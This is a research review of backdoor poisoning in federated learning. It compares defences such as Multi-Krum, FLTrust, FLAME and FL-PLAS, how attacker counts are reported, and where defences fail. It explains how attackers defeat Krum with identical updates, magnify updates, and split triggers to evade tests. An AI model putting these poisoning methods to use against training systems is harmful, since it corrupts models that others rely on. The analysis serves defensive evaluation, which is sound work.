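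The last column of the table also shows that stopping a backdoor doesn't require blocking most of the poisoned updates. FLTrust admitted 64% of them and still held ASR near 21%, while FLAME admitted only 22% and had a higher ASR. FLTrust may have given little weight to the poisoned updates it admitted. Its rescaling probably helped too, because it removes any advantage of length. The poisoned updates were presumably longer, since the poisoned clients trained for six passes over their data and honest clients for two.

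Multi-Krum's accuracy was only 1.2 points below the undefended model's, which is a bit surprising given how many honest updates it discarded. It removed two updates in every round, but four poisoned clients in 100 supply only 0.4 updates per round on average. About four-fifths of the discarded updates must therefore have come from honest clients, so Multi-Krum rejected roughly one honest update in six.

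When the attackers divided the trigger among themselves, ASR was lower under all four defences, and the order stayed the same: 3.0% for Multi-Krum, 6.6% for FLTrust, 8.8% for FLAME and 60.7% for clipping with noise. On Fashion-MNIST with the full trigger, Multi-Krum had 88.4% accuracy and an ASR of 1.4%, better on both measures than FLTrust (87.6% and 2.7%) and FLAME (87.3% and 1.7%). Clipping with noise was again the most accurate, at 89.0%, but again did little to stop the backdoor, with an ASR of 66.2%. The defences differed little on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which is an easy task. Every defence cut ASR from 92.0% to below 0.5%, and the accuracies were between 98.5% and 99.1%.

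### Repairing the model afterwards

Lian and colleagues also tried to repair undefended CIFAR-10 models after the attack, using the same 100 clean images that FLTrust had. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 80.4% and ASR only from 87.0% to 85.6%. Retraining on the clean images without pruning gave almost the same accuracy (80.5%) and ASR (86.0%), so most of the lost accuracy must be due to retraining on so few images.

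Neural Cleanse lowered ASR further, to 20.9%, but reduced accuracy by 6.5 points. It searches for a small pattern, which should resemble the trigger, that makes the model assign images of any kind to one class. It then retrains the model to give the correct labels when that pattern is present. FLTrust reached almost the same ASR with the same images and lost no accuracy, but it needs access to individual updates throughout training, whereas a repair needs only the finished model. A repair may therefore be the only option if secure aggregation hides the updates or the server detects the problem late.

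### The cost when nobody attacks

All these accuracies come from runs with attackers. They show how accurate a model would be on a server under attack, but they are a poor measure of how much accuracy the defence itself gives up, because the attack affects accuracy too. In one of Dao and colleagues' experiments, a language model that classified the sentiment of tweets lost more than 3% of its accuracy when an attack with magnified updates began, then gradually recovered. A defence that blocks such an attack can seem to lose no accuracy, or even to improve it, because the attack has damaged the undefended model used for comparison.

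Clipping with noise may be an example. Under attack on CIFAR-10, it was 0.9 points more accurate than no defence. In an attack-free run with a different seed, the same noise level lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Both gaps are small, but the second is more relevant to an operator, because the defence affects accuracy in every round and most rounds of most systems presumably contain no attacker.

The starting point matters as well. Lian and colleagues began with a trained model, and so did Dao and colleagues in their attack experiments, where plain FedAvg had trained the CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds before the defence took over. A defence can then inherit accuracy that it could never have produced. Dao and colleagues' attack-free runs avoid this, because they trained each model from scratch under its defence. The first section gave the worst results, those of the median, RLR and FoolsGold.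 The other aggregation rules came closer to FedAvg's 74.8%:

| Rule | Accuracy from scratch, no attack (%) | Below FedAvg (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, without noise | 73.3 | 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8 | 4.0 |
| RFA | 68.9 | 5.9 |
| Krum | 68.2 | 6.6 |

Gaps of one or two points in these figures are probably noise. The benchmark gives Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates, which is zero here, so it discards nothing and should match FedAvg exactly. It reached 72.5%, which is 2.3 points away from FedAvg. Unless some other setting differed, two runs of the same method can differ by that much.

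The filters' false alarm rates also predicted accuracy poorly. FLAME wrongly flagged 39.3% of updates in rounds without attackers and reached 72.6% accuracy, about the same as Multi-Krum, which had no false alarms. RFLBAT flagged only 7.7% and reached 70.7%. Losing some honest updates seems to do little harm as long as enough remain and the same clients aren't excluded every time. The exception is BackdoorIndicator, which flagged nearly everything.

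The 6.6 points of accuracy lost with Krum are hard to reconcile with the 45.4 points lost in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used α = 0.5 and excluded most of each round's updates, so neither the attack nor the rule is an obvious explanation. The server's learning rate might explain the difference. At a rate of 1, the global model becomes the chosen client's model each round. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for defences that use one. If that included Krum, the global model moved only a tenth of the way towards the chosen client's model each round, and the peculiarities of different clients could average out over time.

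Training from scratch with the defence on is a harsh test. An operator could instead train with FedAvg first and switch the defence on later, as the attack experiments do, but this works only if there are no attackers during the unprotected phase. An operator who could be sure of that would hardly need the defence. Dao and colleagues conclude in their ICLR 2026 abstract that some defences lose so much accuracy that it limits where they can be used.

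### One defence, many settings

Most defences have at least one numerical setting that the operator can adjust, such as how many updates Multi-Krum discards, how much agreement RLR requires, or how many masks must contain a parameter in Lockdown. Varying that setting traces a curve of accuracy against ASR, and each published result in these tables is one point on such a curve.

Lian and colleagues measured the accuracy side of such a curve when they searched for a noise level. They trained on CIFAR-10 without attackers, once at each level. The last column below compares the overall length of the noise with the longest update that clipping allows, assuming that they added the noise directly to each of the network's roughly 11 million parameters.

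| Noise σ | Accuracy lost (points) | Length of noise ÷ clipping limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.002 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 16.1 | 3.5 |

At σ = 0.002, the model loses only 4.7 points of accuracy, which is remarkable because the noise in a round is already larger than the largest update a client is allowed to contribute.

They had decided in advance to accept an accuracy loss of at most one point, which led them to σ = 0.0005, and they report the attack only at that noise level. The ASR of 71.5% for clipping with noise therefore applies only under that limit. FLAME had no such limit and lost about four points with its own fixed noise factor. With σ = 0.002, clipping with noise would have had an accuracy of roughly 83%, close to FLAME's 81.5%, but its ASR at that level is unknown. A fairer comparison would set the same limit on accuracy loss for every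 defence, tune each one to stay within it on attack-free runs, and then compare ASR. FLAME also lost the Pareto comparison at only one noise factor, and might not have lost at another.

An implementation bug can change a defence's accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) more than any setting. Lian and colleagues' first implementation also applied the defences to the network's batch-normalisation statistics. These are not ordinary parameters but running averages of the signals inside the network, which it uses to keep later signals on a steady scale. Noise can make them invalid. In a replay with a different network, some of the running variances were negative after 14 rounds, which is impossible for a real variance. Noise at σ = 0.001 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19.9 points with the error and by 2.1 points without it. Before the correction, all 20 FLAME runs with the CIFAR-10 network in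 the table above had crashed within eight rounds. The correction lowered Multi-Krum's ASR but raised FLTrust's, and the share of poisoned updates that FLTrust admitted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

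## What does a stated number of poisoned clients mean?

Two experiments tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 against what looks like the same attacker. ASR under FLTrust was 20.6% in Lian and colleagues' comparison of four defences, but 68.7% in *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a defence where honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to resist them. Both experiments had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and used the same α and the same amount of clean data on the server. In both, the poisoned clients put the trigger on 5 of every 64 training images, and the attacker seems to have controlled four clients.

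The biggest difference is how often the attackers took part. Both experiments had "four poisoned clients out of 100", but Lian and colleagues' server drew clients at random, so a round contained 0.4 poisoned clients on average. Zhang and colleagues put four poisoned clients into every round, so their attacker sent ten times as many malicious updates per round. The experiments also differed in learning rates and in the amount of local training, so participation may not explain the whole gap.

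### Several quantities under one name

The malicious fraction is the share of all clients that the attacker controls. The server's average depends on how many of those clients take part in a given round, which the fraction does not directly measure. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, a 2023 paper on a filtering defence, defines its malicious rate as compromised clients divided by all clients. However, its experiments put zero to four malicious clients among the ten selected in each round and label these settings 0 to 0.4, which are fractions of the selected clients. The set-up follows DBA, an attack that splits a trigger among several clients. DBA's image experiments had 100 clients. If the FLD experiments also had 100, four attackers would be a rate of 0.04 by the paper's own definition.

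The same paper also calls the proportion of compromised clients a "poisoning rate". Zhang and colleagues call the poisoned data rate, the share of triggered images in a poisoned client's training batches, the "poison ratio". The proportion of compromised clients and the poisoned data rate can vary independently. In Huang and colleagues' *Lockdown* experiments, a tenth of the clients put the trigger on half of their data, so about 5% of all training images carried it. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, about 0.3% of all training images carried the trigger, sixteen times lower, although the proportion of malicious clients was only two and a half times lower.

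Selected clients don't always deliver an update. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate clients with slow hardware and unreliable connections, so some fail to upload in time. They point out that several attacks need extra computation, which makes a poisoned client more likely to miss the deadline.

An update that does arrive may count for more or less than the others. Chen and colleagues weight clients by the size of their datasets, as the original FedAvg does. With all ten clients in the Flower tutorial's split taking part, a single poisoned client would have 19% of the weight if it were the largest and 2% if it were the smallest. Dao and colleagues limit this variation by capping each client at 500 training samples.

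### The attacker's budget

Lian and colleagues combine these quantities in an attacker budget of five numbers:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\, U,\, P,\, \Omega,\, Q)$$

|𝓜| is the number of clients the attacker controls and *U* the number of malicious updates they submit. *P* is the number of poisoned training samples behind those updates, Ω the sum of the updates' weights in the average, and *Q* the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples.

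Lian and colleagues needed these numbers to test a claim about DBA. Earlier studies had compared four clients, each with a quarter of the trigger, with one client that had the whole trigger. Both sides used the same number of trigger pixels, but the four clients submitted more updates. The table gives the expected budgets for four of Lian and colleagues' attackers over 200 rounds of random selection. Samples and pixels are relative to the first row.

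| Attacker | Clients | Updates | Total weight | Poisoned samples | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients, whole trigger | 4 | 80 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Four clients, a quarter of the trigger each | 4 | 80 | 8 | 100% | 25% |
| Four clients, whole trigger on a quarter as many images | 4 | 80 | 8 | 25% | about 25% |
| One client, whole trigger | 1 | 20 | 2 | 25% | 25% |

The first three attackers would all appear as "4% malicious" in most papers. The second row can match the first in number of samples or the third in number of pixels. A split trigger cannot match a whole one in both, because each poisoned image carries only part of the split trigger.

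The budget leaves out the size of the updates. In DBA's single-shot image experiments, attackers scaled their updates by 100, which cancels the dilution when each update has a weight of 1/100. An attacker who does this has the same five numbers as one who sends the update unchanged. This doesn't affect the comparisons in the table, because none of those attackers scaled up their updates, but it would matter in a comparison between papers. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers that use DBA as a test, and only one stated whether the updates were scaled.

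### Forced and random selection

An experimenter can either force poisoned clients into chosen rounds or let the server select them like any other client. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) calls the first approach "persistent" when the same clients attack in every round of the attack period. In its "random" setting, the attacker controls a percentage of clients and attacks whenever the server selects one, so some rounds contain no malicious updates and others contain several.

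Fang and Chen (2023) argue in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* that forced selection is unrealistic, because a server can't tell which clients are malicious and so can't guarantee them places. They drew participants at random from 20 clients, four of them malicious, so on average a fifth of the participants in each round were malicious. The selection method could determine whether an attack worked. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, DBA failed under random selection even against plain FedAvg, while Fang and Chen's own attack succeeded under both kinds of selection.

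There is a reasonable case for a fixed schedule. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) compares random sampling with a "fixed frequency" attack, in which one attacker appears every *f* rounds. If a fraction ε of clients is malicious and the server draws *m* per round, the two deliver the same number of malicious updates on average when

$$f = \frac{1}{\varepsilon m}$$

With 1% of clients malicious and ten drawn per round, a fixed schedule has an attacker appear every tenth round. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends this design because results vary less between runs, which makes methods easier to compare. The schedule approximates random selection well if attackers are rare enough that a round almost never contains two, but even then it removes the long gaps that random selection produces. With one poisoned client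 in 100, random selection gives an average wait of ten rounds, but there is a 12% chance that the attacker misses 20 rounds in a row.

Forced selection can also serve as a stress test for defences, and Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in every round as an extreme case. A defence that passes this test may not be safe against weaker attackers. FoolsGold, for example, relies on finding similar updates, and there are more of these when four attackers are in every round than when a single attacker appears occasionally.

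Many papers don't give enough information to identify the kind of test used. Of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues examined, four did not report how many clients ran DBA, and eight did not state whether those clients were forced into rounds or sampled.

### What random selection delivers

Suppose *K* of *N* clients are poisoned and the server draws *m* different clients. The number of poisoned clients in the round, *X*, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

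$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{m-k}}{\binom{N}{m}}, \qquad \text{mean}=\frac{mK}{N}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* poisoned and *m* − *k* benign clients, and the denominator is the number of possible draws. The table applies this formula to 100 clients, with ten drawn per round. The last five columns give the percentage of rounds with each number of poisoned clients.

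| Poisoned clients | Mean per round | None | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 65.2 | 30.0 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 33.0 | 40.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 62.6 |
| 69 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 99.1 |

With ten poisoned clients, at least one appears in 67% of rounds, two or more appear in 26%, and the mean is one per round. A schedule of exactly one per round therefore has the same average as random selection but is much more regular. With four poisoned clients, random selection would put all four in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, this happens every time if the attacker controls only those four.

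The number of clients drawn per round also matters. If 10% of clients are poisoned and the server draws ten from 100, about one round in three has only benign updates. If it draws 100 from 10,000, this happens about once in 40,000 rounds, even though the malicious share of updates still averages 10%.

Chen and colleagues use similar calculations to argue that much of the literature exaggerates the threat. They state that an attacker who wants at least four clients in a round with 99% probability must control at least 71 of 100. The correct number is 69. Theirs is correct for drawing with replacement, where the server could pick the same client twice in one round. The correction hardly weakens their argument, since no one expects an attacker to control 69% of clients. However, the 99% requirement accounts for much of the high number, since 40 poisoned clients are enough for an average of four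 per round.

Their second calculation is more misleading. If the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, they give the chance of an attack lasting five rounds as 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that one particular client is selected in five given rounds running. An attacker with ten clients doesn't need the same one each time. The chance that at least one of the ten is present in each of the five rounds is

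$$0.67^5 \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. Over a 300-round attack, a run of five such rounds somewhere is almost certain. Random selection therefore makes it hard for an attacker to have many clients in one round, but doesn't prevent one with 10% of clients from attacking for several rounds in succession.

### The same number of updates on two schedules

Lian and colleagues ran their attacks under both random and forced client selection, with the same expected number of malicious updates. Four poisoned clients selected at random over 200 rounds send about 80 updates in total, and four forced into 20 consecutive rounds send exactly 80. One poisoned client sends about 20 under random selection and exactly 20 under forced selection.

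At the end of the attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models, the single attacker had reached an ASR of 51.5% with random selection and 74.0% with forced selection. Four attackers had reached 87.0% and 92.0%. The more concentrated attack, with forced selection, was stronger at that point, presumably because benign clients had fewer rounds in which to undo it. After 100 benign rounds, however, random selection had the higher ASR for four attackers. The total number of malicious updates is therefore not enough to describe an attack.

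Under random selection, the total number of poisoned updates also varies from run to run. A single poisoned client sends 20 updates on average in 200 rounds, but anything from 12 to 28 would not be unusual. Lian and colleagues used the same sequence of client draws for all the attacks they compared, so that chance differences in the draws would not favour one attack. Comparisons between separate papers lack this safeguard, so the number of poisoned updates that actually arrived is more informative than the expected number.

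### Putting "10% malicious" on a common axis

The most useful single figure is probably the malicious share of the aggregation weight, averaged over the rounds of the attack. If the weights in each round add up to one, this is Ω divided by the number of rounds. With equal weights, it is the malicious share of updates:

| Experiment | Stated attacker | Malicious updates | Rounds | Mean share of updates |
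|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, CIFAR-10 | 100 attacked rounds | 100 | 500 | 2% |
| Lian and colleagues, random | 4 of 100 clients | about 80 | 200 | 4% |
| Dao and colleagues, random | 10% of clients | about 300 | 300 | 10% |
| Fang and Chen, component tests | 1 of 10 clients, all selected | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Lian and colleagues, forced | 4 of 100 clients | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, forced | 4 of the 10 selected | 240 | 60 | 40% |

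The last row covers the first 60 rounds of the attack, the earliest point at which Zhang and colleagues report results. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* does not state a fraction of malicious clients, but an attacker with 2% of clients would send about as many updates if clients were selected at random.

Two rows can both be called "10% malicious" and have the same mean share of poisoned clients, yet differ in how often the attacker takes part. Dao and colleagues' attacker is absent from a third of rounds, while Fang and Chen's takes part in every round. Readers also can't tell from the phrase how long the attack lasts, how much of each poisoned client's data carries the trigger, whether the attacker magnifies the updates, or whether poisoned clients share a dataset. Dao and colleagues give each poisoned client different data, unlike some earlier experiments.

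To compare two studies by their number of poisoned clients, a reader needs the number of malicious updates in each round and their aggregation weights. The comparison is valid only if the attack length, poisoned data rate and magnification also match. When a defence is running, the count should include all malicious updates submitted to the server, with a separate count of those the defence admitted. If only admitted updates were counted, an effective filter would make the attack look smaller than it was.

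## How do accuracy and attack success change as poisoned clients are added?

In a sweep, researchers train the same system several times, changing only the number of poisoned clients, and plot accuracy and ASR against that number. Without a defence, ASR usually starts at a floor set by the errors the model makes on triggered images even without an attack, then climbs and flattens out below 100%. Under some defences, ASR stays near the floor over a wide range of poisoned-client counts and then jumps.

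The ten-client example from the first section gives a rough idea of where the climb begins. There, a benign client moved a parameter by −0.020 and a poisoned client moved it by +0.400. If poisoned clients send a share *p* of all updates, the average push is

$$0.400\,p-0.020\,(1-p)$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 4.8%. Below that share, honest training undoes the backdoor faster than the attacker can build it up. This is a caricature, because honest clients don't push steadily against a backdoor that is absent from their data. But it does show how much depends on the strength of each attacker. If poisoned clients magnify their updates tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

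An early result shows the same dependence. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 malicious participants (0.01%) were enough to make the backdoor work half the time when they manipulated their updates as well as their training data. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants (0.5%) for the same success rate.

Benign accuracy changes much less than attack success, since poisoned clients also train on ordinary data. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) raised the share of malicious clients to 90%, with each putting the backdoor in 30% of its data. With a pixel trigger and no defence, accuracy stayed at 97% on MNIST but fell from 79% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 34% on CIFAR-100.

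### From one attacker to several

The best evidence on the rise in ASR comes from Lian and colleagues, who ran several versions (arms) of each experiment with the same clients, data and sequence of client draws. The table compares three arms: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers who all use the whole trigger, and four attackers who each use a different quarter of it. It gives the mean ASR and standard deviation over five seeds after 200 rounds with random client selection and no defence. The MLP is a simple network without the image-specific layers of the other three models.

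| Dataset and network | One attacker (%) | Four attackers (%) | Four attackers, split trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 ± 12.6 | 99.3 ± 0.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| MNIST, small CNN | 41.5 ± 24.6 | 92.0 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 49.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 ± 29.1 | 97.8 ± 2.2 | 99.4 ± 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 29.9 ± 26.2 | 94.4 ± 4.9 | 40.6 ± 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 ± 7.3 | 87.0 ± 4.7 | 86.4 ± 4.5 |
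| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 ± 11.1 | 81.1 ± 3.5 | 75.4 ± 7.4 |

Going from one attacker to four raised ASR most where a single attacker did badly, and least on MNIST with the MLP, where ASR was already close to its maximum. Lian and colleagues compared fewer and more attackers in 30 settings, including some with forced selection, a traffic-sign dataset, 14 attackers or measurements taken after the attack. Adding attackers raised ASR in every seed of all 30 settings, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points.

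Adding attackers also made the results far more predictable. The standard deviation was as high as 29 points with one attacker but never exceeded 5 with four. The result with a lone attacker depends on which client it controls and when the server selects it, so a single run with few attackers is nearly useless.

The 14-attacker results can't be plotted on the same curve as those for 1 and 4 attackers, because they seem to have a different baseline. On Fashion-MNIST with the CNN, attack success at the end of the attack was 74.5 points higher with 14 attackers than with one. Adding that to the 29.9% in the table gives 104.4%, so the comparison must use other single-attacker runs.

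Adding attackers also adds malicious updates, and most of the gain in attack success seems to come from the extra updates. Lian and colleagues partly reproduced the original set-up of DBA, in which attackers submit magnified updates one after another. A single attacker who submitted four of these updates finished 3.5 points above four attackers who submitted one each, but was 6.1 points below them after 100 benign rounds.

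None of the 30 settings used a defence. The runs with Multi-Krum, FLTrust and the other defences always had four attackers, so they can't show how accuracy and attack success change under each defence as attackers are added.

### Splitting the trigger, and testing the pieces

With four attackers and both sides tuned equally, splitting the trigger changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The large losses in the table for the small CNNs are largely due to tuning. Lian and colleagues set the poisoned clients' local training to two passes because that was enough for the whole trigger. With six passes, the split trigger did slightly better on average than the whole one.

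Those losses also show how an average can mislead. A mean of 36.0% with a standard deviation of 49.2 is about what two runs near 90% and three near zero would produce. The attack either worked or failed in each of the five runs, and no run came close to the average.

The position of the pieces also affected ASR. DBA places its four bars close together in one corner of the image. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners on CIFAR-10, ASR measured after 100 benign rounds rose by 2.3 points for the whole trigger and 28.5 points for the split trigger, which went from 9.6 points behind the whole trigger to 16.6 points ahead.

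A model trained on pieces of the trigger also responds to single pieces. In the main experiment, the most effective piece had a median ASR of 86% of the whole trigger's, compared with 19% in models whose attackers all used the whole trigger. In 19 of the 60 split-trigger models, one piece alone had an ASR of at least 80%. A tester who tries only the whole trigger would miss several backdoors that work with a quarter of the pattern.

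Whether a defence passes can depend on whether it is tested with the whole trigger or a single piece. After Neural Cleanse had repaired the VGG-11 models with split triggers, the average ASR was 19.0% for the whole trigger and 23.3% for the best piece, so the repair would meet a 20% limit only if tested with the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues found no model where the repair disabled the whole trigger but left a piece working at least half the time, so the danger was mild in their experiments. But none of the 15 papers they examined had tested single pieces.

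### A sweep that rises and falls

Chen and colleagues got less orderly results when they tested what they call poison ratios, apparently the share of clients that are malicious, of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10%. They used plain FedAvg with no defence and ran up to six attacks on images, text and tables of records. When the data was IID and every client had a fast device and a reliable connection, several attacks were close to their maximum success on many datasets, and the curves were fairly smooth. When the data was uneven and clients could train for different lengths of time or fail to upload, the curves often fell as well as rose.

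The results also varied much more between datasets. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, DBA and two other attacks had a much lower ASR at every malicious share than an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, DBA reached a high ASR at only one share, where benign accuracy also collapsed.

A collapse like that could produce a high ASR without a working backdoor. A model that assigned the attacker's label to every input would have an ASR of 100% and, if the 100 classes were equally common, an accuracy of 1%. Whether or not this happened on Purchase100, a plot of ASR alone would show the broken model as the attack's best result.

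Lian and colleagues saw a rise in every seed, while Chen and colleagues saw frequent dips. Both used random selection, so that can't explain the difference. Uneven labels alone can't explain it either, because Lian and colleagues' split was more uneven (α = 0.5 against 0.9).

The dips are more likely due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs, and moving from 5 to 7 attackers should change ASR much less than moving from 1 to 4. If they ran each point once and their results varied as much between runs as those in the table above, we would expect a few dips even if the underlying curve always rises. Lian and colleagues removed much of this noise by reusing the same draws and including the attacker from the one-attacker setting among the four in the four-attacker setting.

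Some of the dips may be real, though. Failed uploads and unequal client weights make the number of attackers a poor guide to their influence, and Lian and colleagues' experiments had neither. They also tested only patches on images and compared only two attacker counts at a time, which can't reveal a dip in between. The two studies are compatible if adding attackers raises attack success on average, but a single run with seven attackers can easily have lower success than a single run with five.

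### Where an honest majority runs out

The median of ten updates is guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest values only if at most four clients are poisoned. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth values when all ten are sorted from lowest to highest. If every honest client sends a value between −0.03 and +0.01 for some parameter and every poisoned client sends +0.40, then with four poisoned clients the fifth and sixth values are both honest, and the median can't exceed +0.01. With five, the sixth value is +0.40 and the median rises to about 0.2. With six, the median is 0.40 and the honest clients have no influence on it.

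Krum's limit depends on the number of attackers *f* that the server assumes, because *f* sets how many nearest neighbours count towards each score: *n* − *f* − 2 for *n* updates. If *f* is also the true number of attackers, a poisoned update has *f* − 1 accomplices, and they can fill its whole neighbourhood when

$$f-1\geq n-f-2, \qquad\text{that is, when } n\leq 2f+1$$

If the attackers then send identical updates, each one scores zero, so Krum selects one of them. Krum's original guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2. With ten updates, it covers up to three attackers, and five can defeat the rule.

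As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, Krum and similar rules aim to make training converge and don't guarantee that the model is free of backdoors. The rules also assume IID data. Poisoned updates can get through even when the number of poisoned clients is well below the limit, as in the earlier example where Multi-Krum kept the poisoned update and discarded the frog updates.

An honest majority may not be enough for other median-based defences either. FL-Defender compares each client with a reference built from the median of each dimension of the measurements. Ye and colleagues tested it with 30% of clients poisoned and a different amount of noise added to each client's images. The defence failed, even though the honest and malicious clients were clearly separate on a two-axis plot. Ye and colleagues found that the median along one of those axes may have come from a malicious client.

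Multi-Krum has an additional limit, because the server decides in advance how many updates to discard. Lian and colleagues set *f* = 2 and kept eight of every ten updates, so at least one poisoned update is kept whenever three or more of the ten are poisoned. The table shows how often a random draw of ten clients from 100 includes three or more poisoned clients, and how often it includes five or more, which is enough to break the median.

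| Poisoned clients out of 100 | Rounds with three or more (%) | Rounds with five or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 31.9 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 62.7 | 13.8 |
| 40 | 84.6 | 36.1 |
| 50 | 95.4 | 63.0 |

Lian and colleagues used four poisoned clients, so their Multi-Krum almost never received more malicious updates than it could discard. Its ASR of 9.4% on CIFAR-10 therefore does not show how it would perform with twenty. A sweep over the number of poisoned clients in *BackFed* would show Multi-Krum's best-case performance, because the benchmark gives it the true number of malicious updates, which no real server knows.

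The table also shows that a defence with a limit at half of the updates fails gradually as the poisoned share of clients approaches 50%. With ten clients per round and 30% of all clients poisoned, the attacker controls at least half of the updates in one round out of seven. If the server draws 100 clients from 10,000, this almost never happens at 30% poisoned, but it happens in about 3% of rounds at 40% and in 54% at 50%. Larger rounds therefore move the failure point closer to one half and make the drop steeper.

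In practice, defences weaken at different shares of poisoned clients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used 30 clients in every round, with a constant share of them poisoned. On MNIST, FLAME worked best below 40% and then gradually got worse. LFighter, a defence against flipped labels, failed suddenly above 20% on MNIST and above 40% on CIFAR-10. Krum still worked on MNIST at 60%, well above the share its guarantee covers, but failed at 80%. The researchers attribute its success at 60% to pre-training. Krum may also have benefited because the attack did nothing to make the poisoned updates identical, which the worst case requires.

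FLTrust does not need most clients to be honest, because it compares them with the server's own data rather than with one another. It kept the attack success rate of pixel triggers at or below 11% when 90% of clients were malicious.

### More poison can help the defender

An attacker can also increase the poisoned data rate, but this may make it easier for a filter to stop the attack. Ye and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients poisoned. When each client held only two classes, FoolsGold failed completely at a rate of 0.2 but stopped the attack at 0.4 and 0.5.

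FoolsGold compares the updates that clients make to the model's last layer. When each client has data from only two classes, its update to that layer mostly reflects which two they are, so poisoned clients with different classes send dissimilar updates. As more of the poisoned clients' data carries the same target label, their updates presumably become more similar and FoolsGold can detect them.

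The same thing happened when poisoned clients trained for longer. FLAME failed when they made one pass over their data, but succeeded at three, six and nine passes. Ye and colleagues conclude that these defences succeed only if the attacker is greedy, and they regard this as a lack of robustness. ASR was high at every setting against four of the nine defences they tested, including FLTrust.

Without a defence, poisoning more of each client's data generally makes the attack stronger, so an experimenter who tunes the attack on FedAvg will tend to choose a high poisoning rate, which may be the easiest for a filter to detect. Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attackers put the trigger on only 8% of each batch, below the lowest rate in Ye and colleagues' sweep, and still reached 87.0% attack success against an undefended server. A fair test of a filter should therefore vary both the poisoning rate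 per client and the number of poisoned clients, and report the worst combination.

### Can a defence withstand 90% malicious clients?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose FL-PLAS, a defence that does not need an honest majority because clients share only part of the model. Each client uploads the early layers, which turn an image into features, and keeps its own final layers, which turn those features into a label. The researchers got the idea by swapping parts between a clean and a backdoored MNIST model. The backdoor always worked with the backdoored model's final layers and never with the clean model's.

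The table gives their results with 90% malicious clients. The last two rows use CIFAR-10. The semantic trigger is a green car, and the rare-input trigger is an aircraft facing southwest.

| Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, FLTrust (%) | ASR, FL-PLAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger, MNIST | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35 | 11 | 5 |
| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
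| Semantic trigger | 46 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rare-input trigger | 84 | 85 | 47 |

The 10% on MNIST probably doesn't indicate a backdoor, because a clean model had the same score, as expected if the test included images of the target digit. FL-PLAS did much worse on rare inputs. It still beat the alternatives, but the attacker succeeded almost half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of low backdoor accuracy under all three kinds of attack.

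These figures are also averages over several models, unlike the other defences' figures. Under FL-PLAS the server never has a complete model, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues test each benign client's own model and average the results. When 90% of clients are malicious, there are ten such models, so an average of 5% could mean 5% for every client, or 50% for one and 0% for the other nine. FLTrust's figures are for the one model that every client receives.

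FL-PLAS protects honest clients who have enough data to train their own final layers, but it doesn't give the operator a clean model to send to a new user. The result also depends on how many layers clients share. In a separate test at 90% on CIFAR-10, sharing 11 layers gave an ASR of 10.9% and sharing 12 gave 36.9%, about the same as the table's figure for no defence. The row labelled 13 shows 0%, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that sharing more layers weakens the defence.

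With no defence on CIFAR-10, an attacker with 90% of clients reached an ASR of only 35%, while Lian and colleagues' attackers reached 87.0% with 4%. The trigger, network and training differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the 90% attack was weak, so resisting it is less impressive than the high percentage of malicious clients makes it seem.

### How to summarise a sweep

A paper that compares many defences can't always print every curve. It might instead give the failure count, which is the lowest number of attackers at which the defence misses a stated target. It might also give the worst or average ASR in the sweep. Here is the ASR of three invented defences at seven attacker counts.

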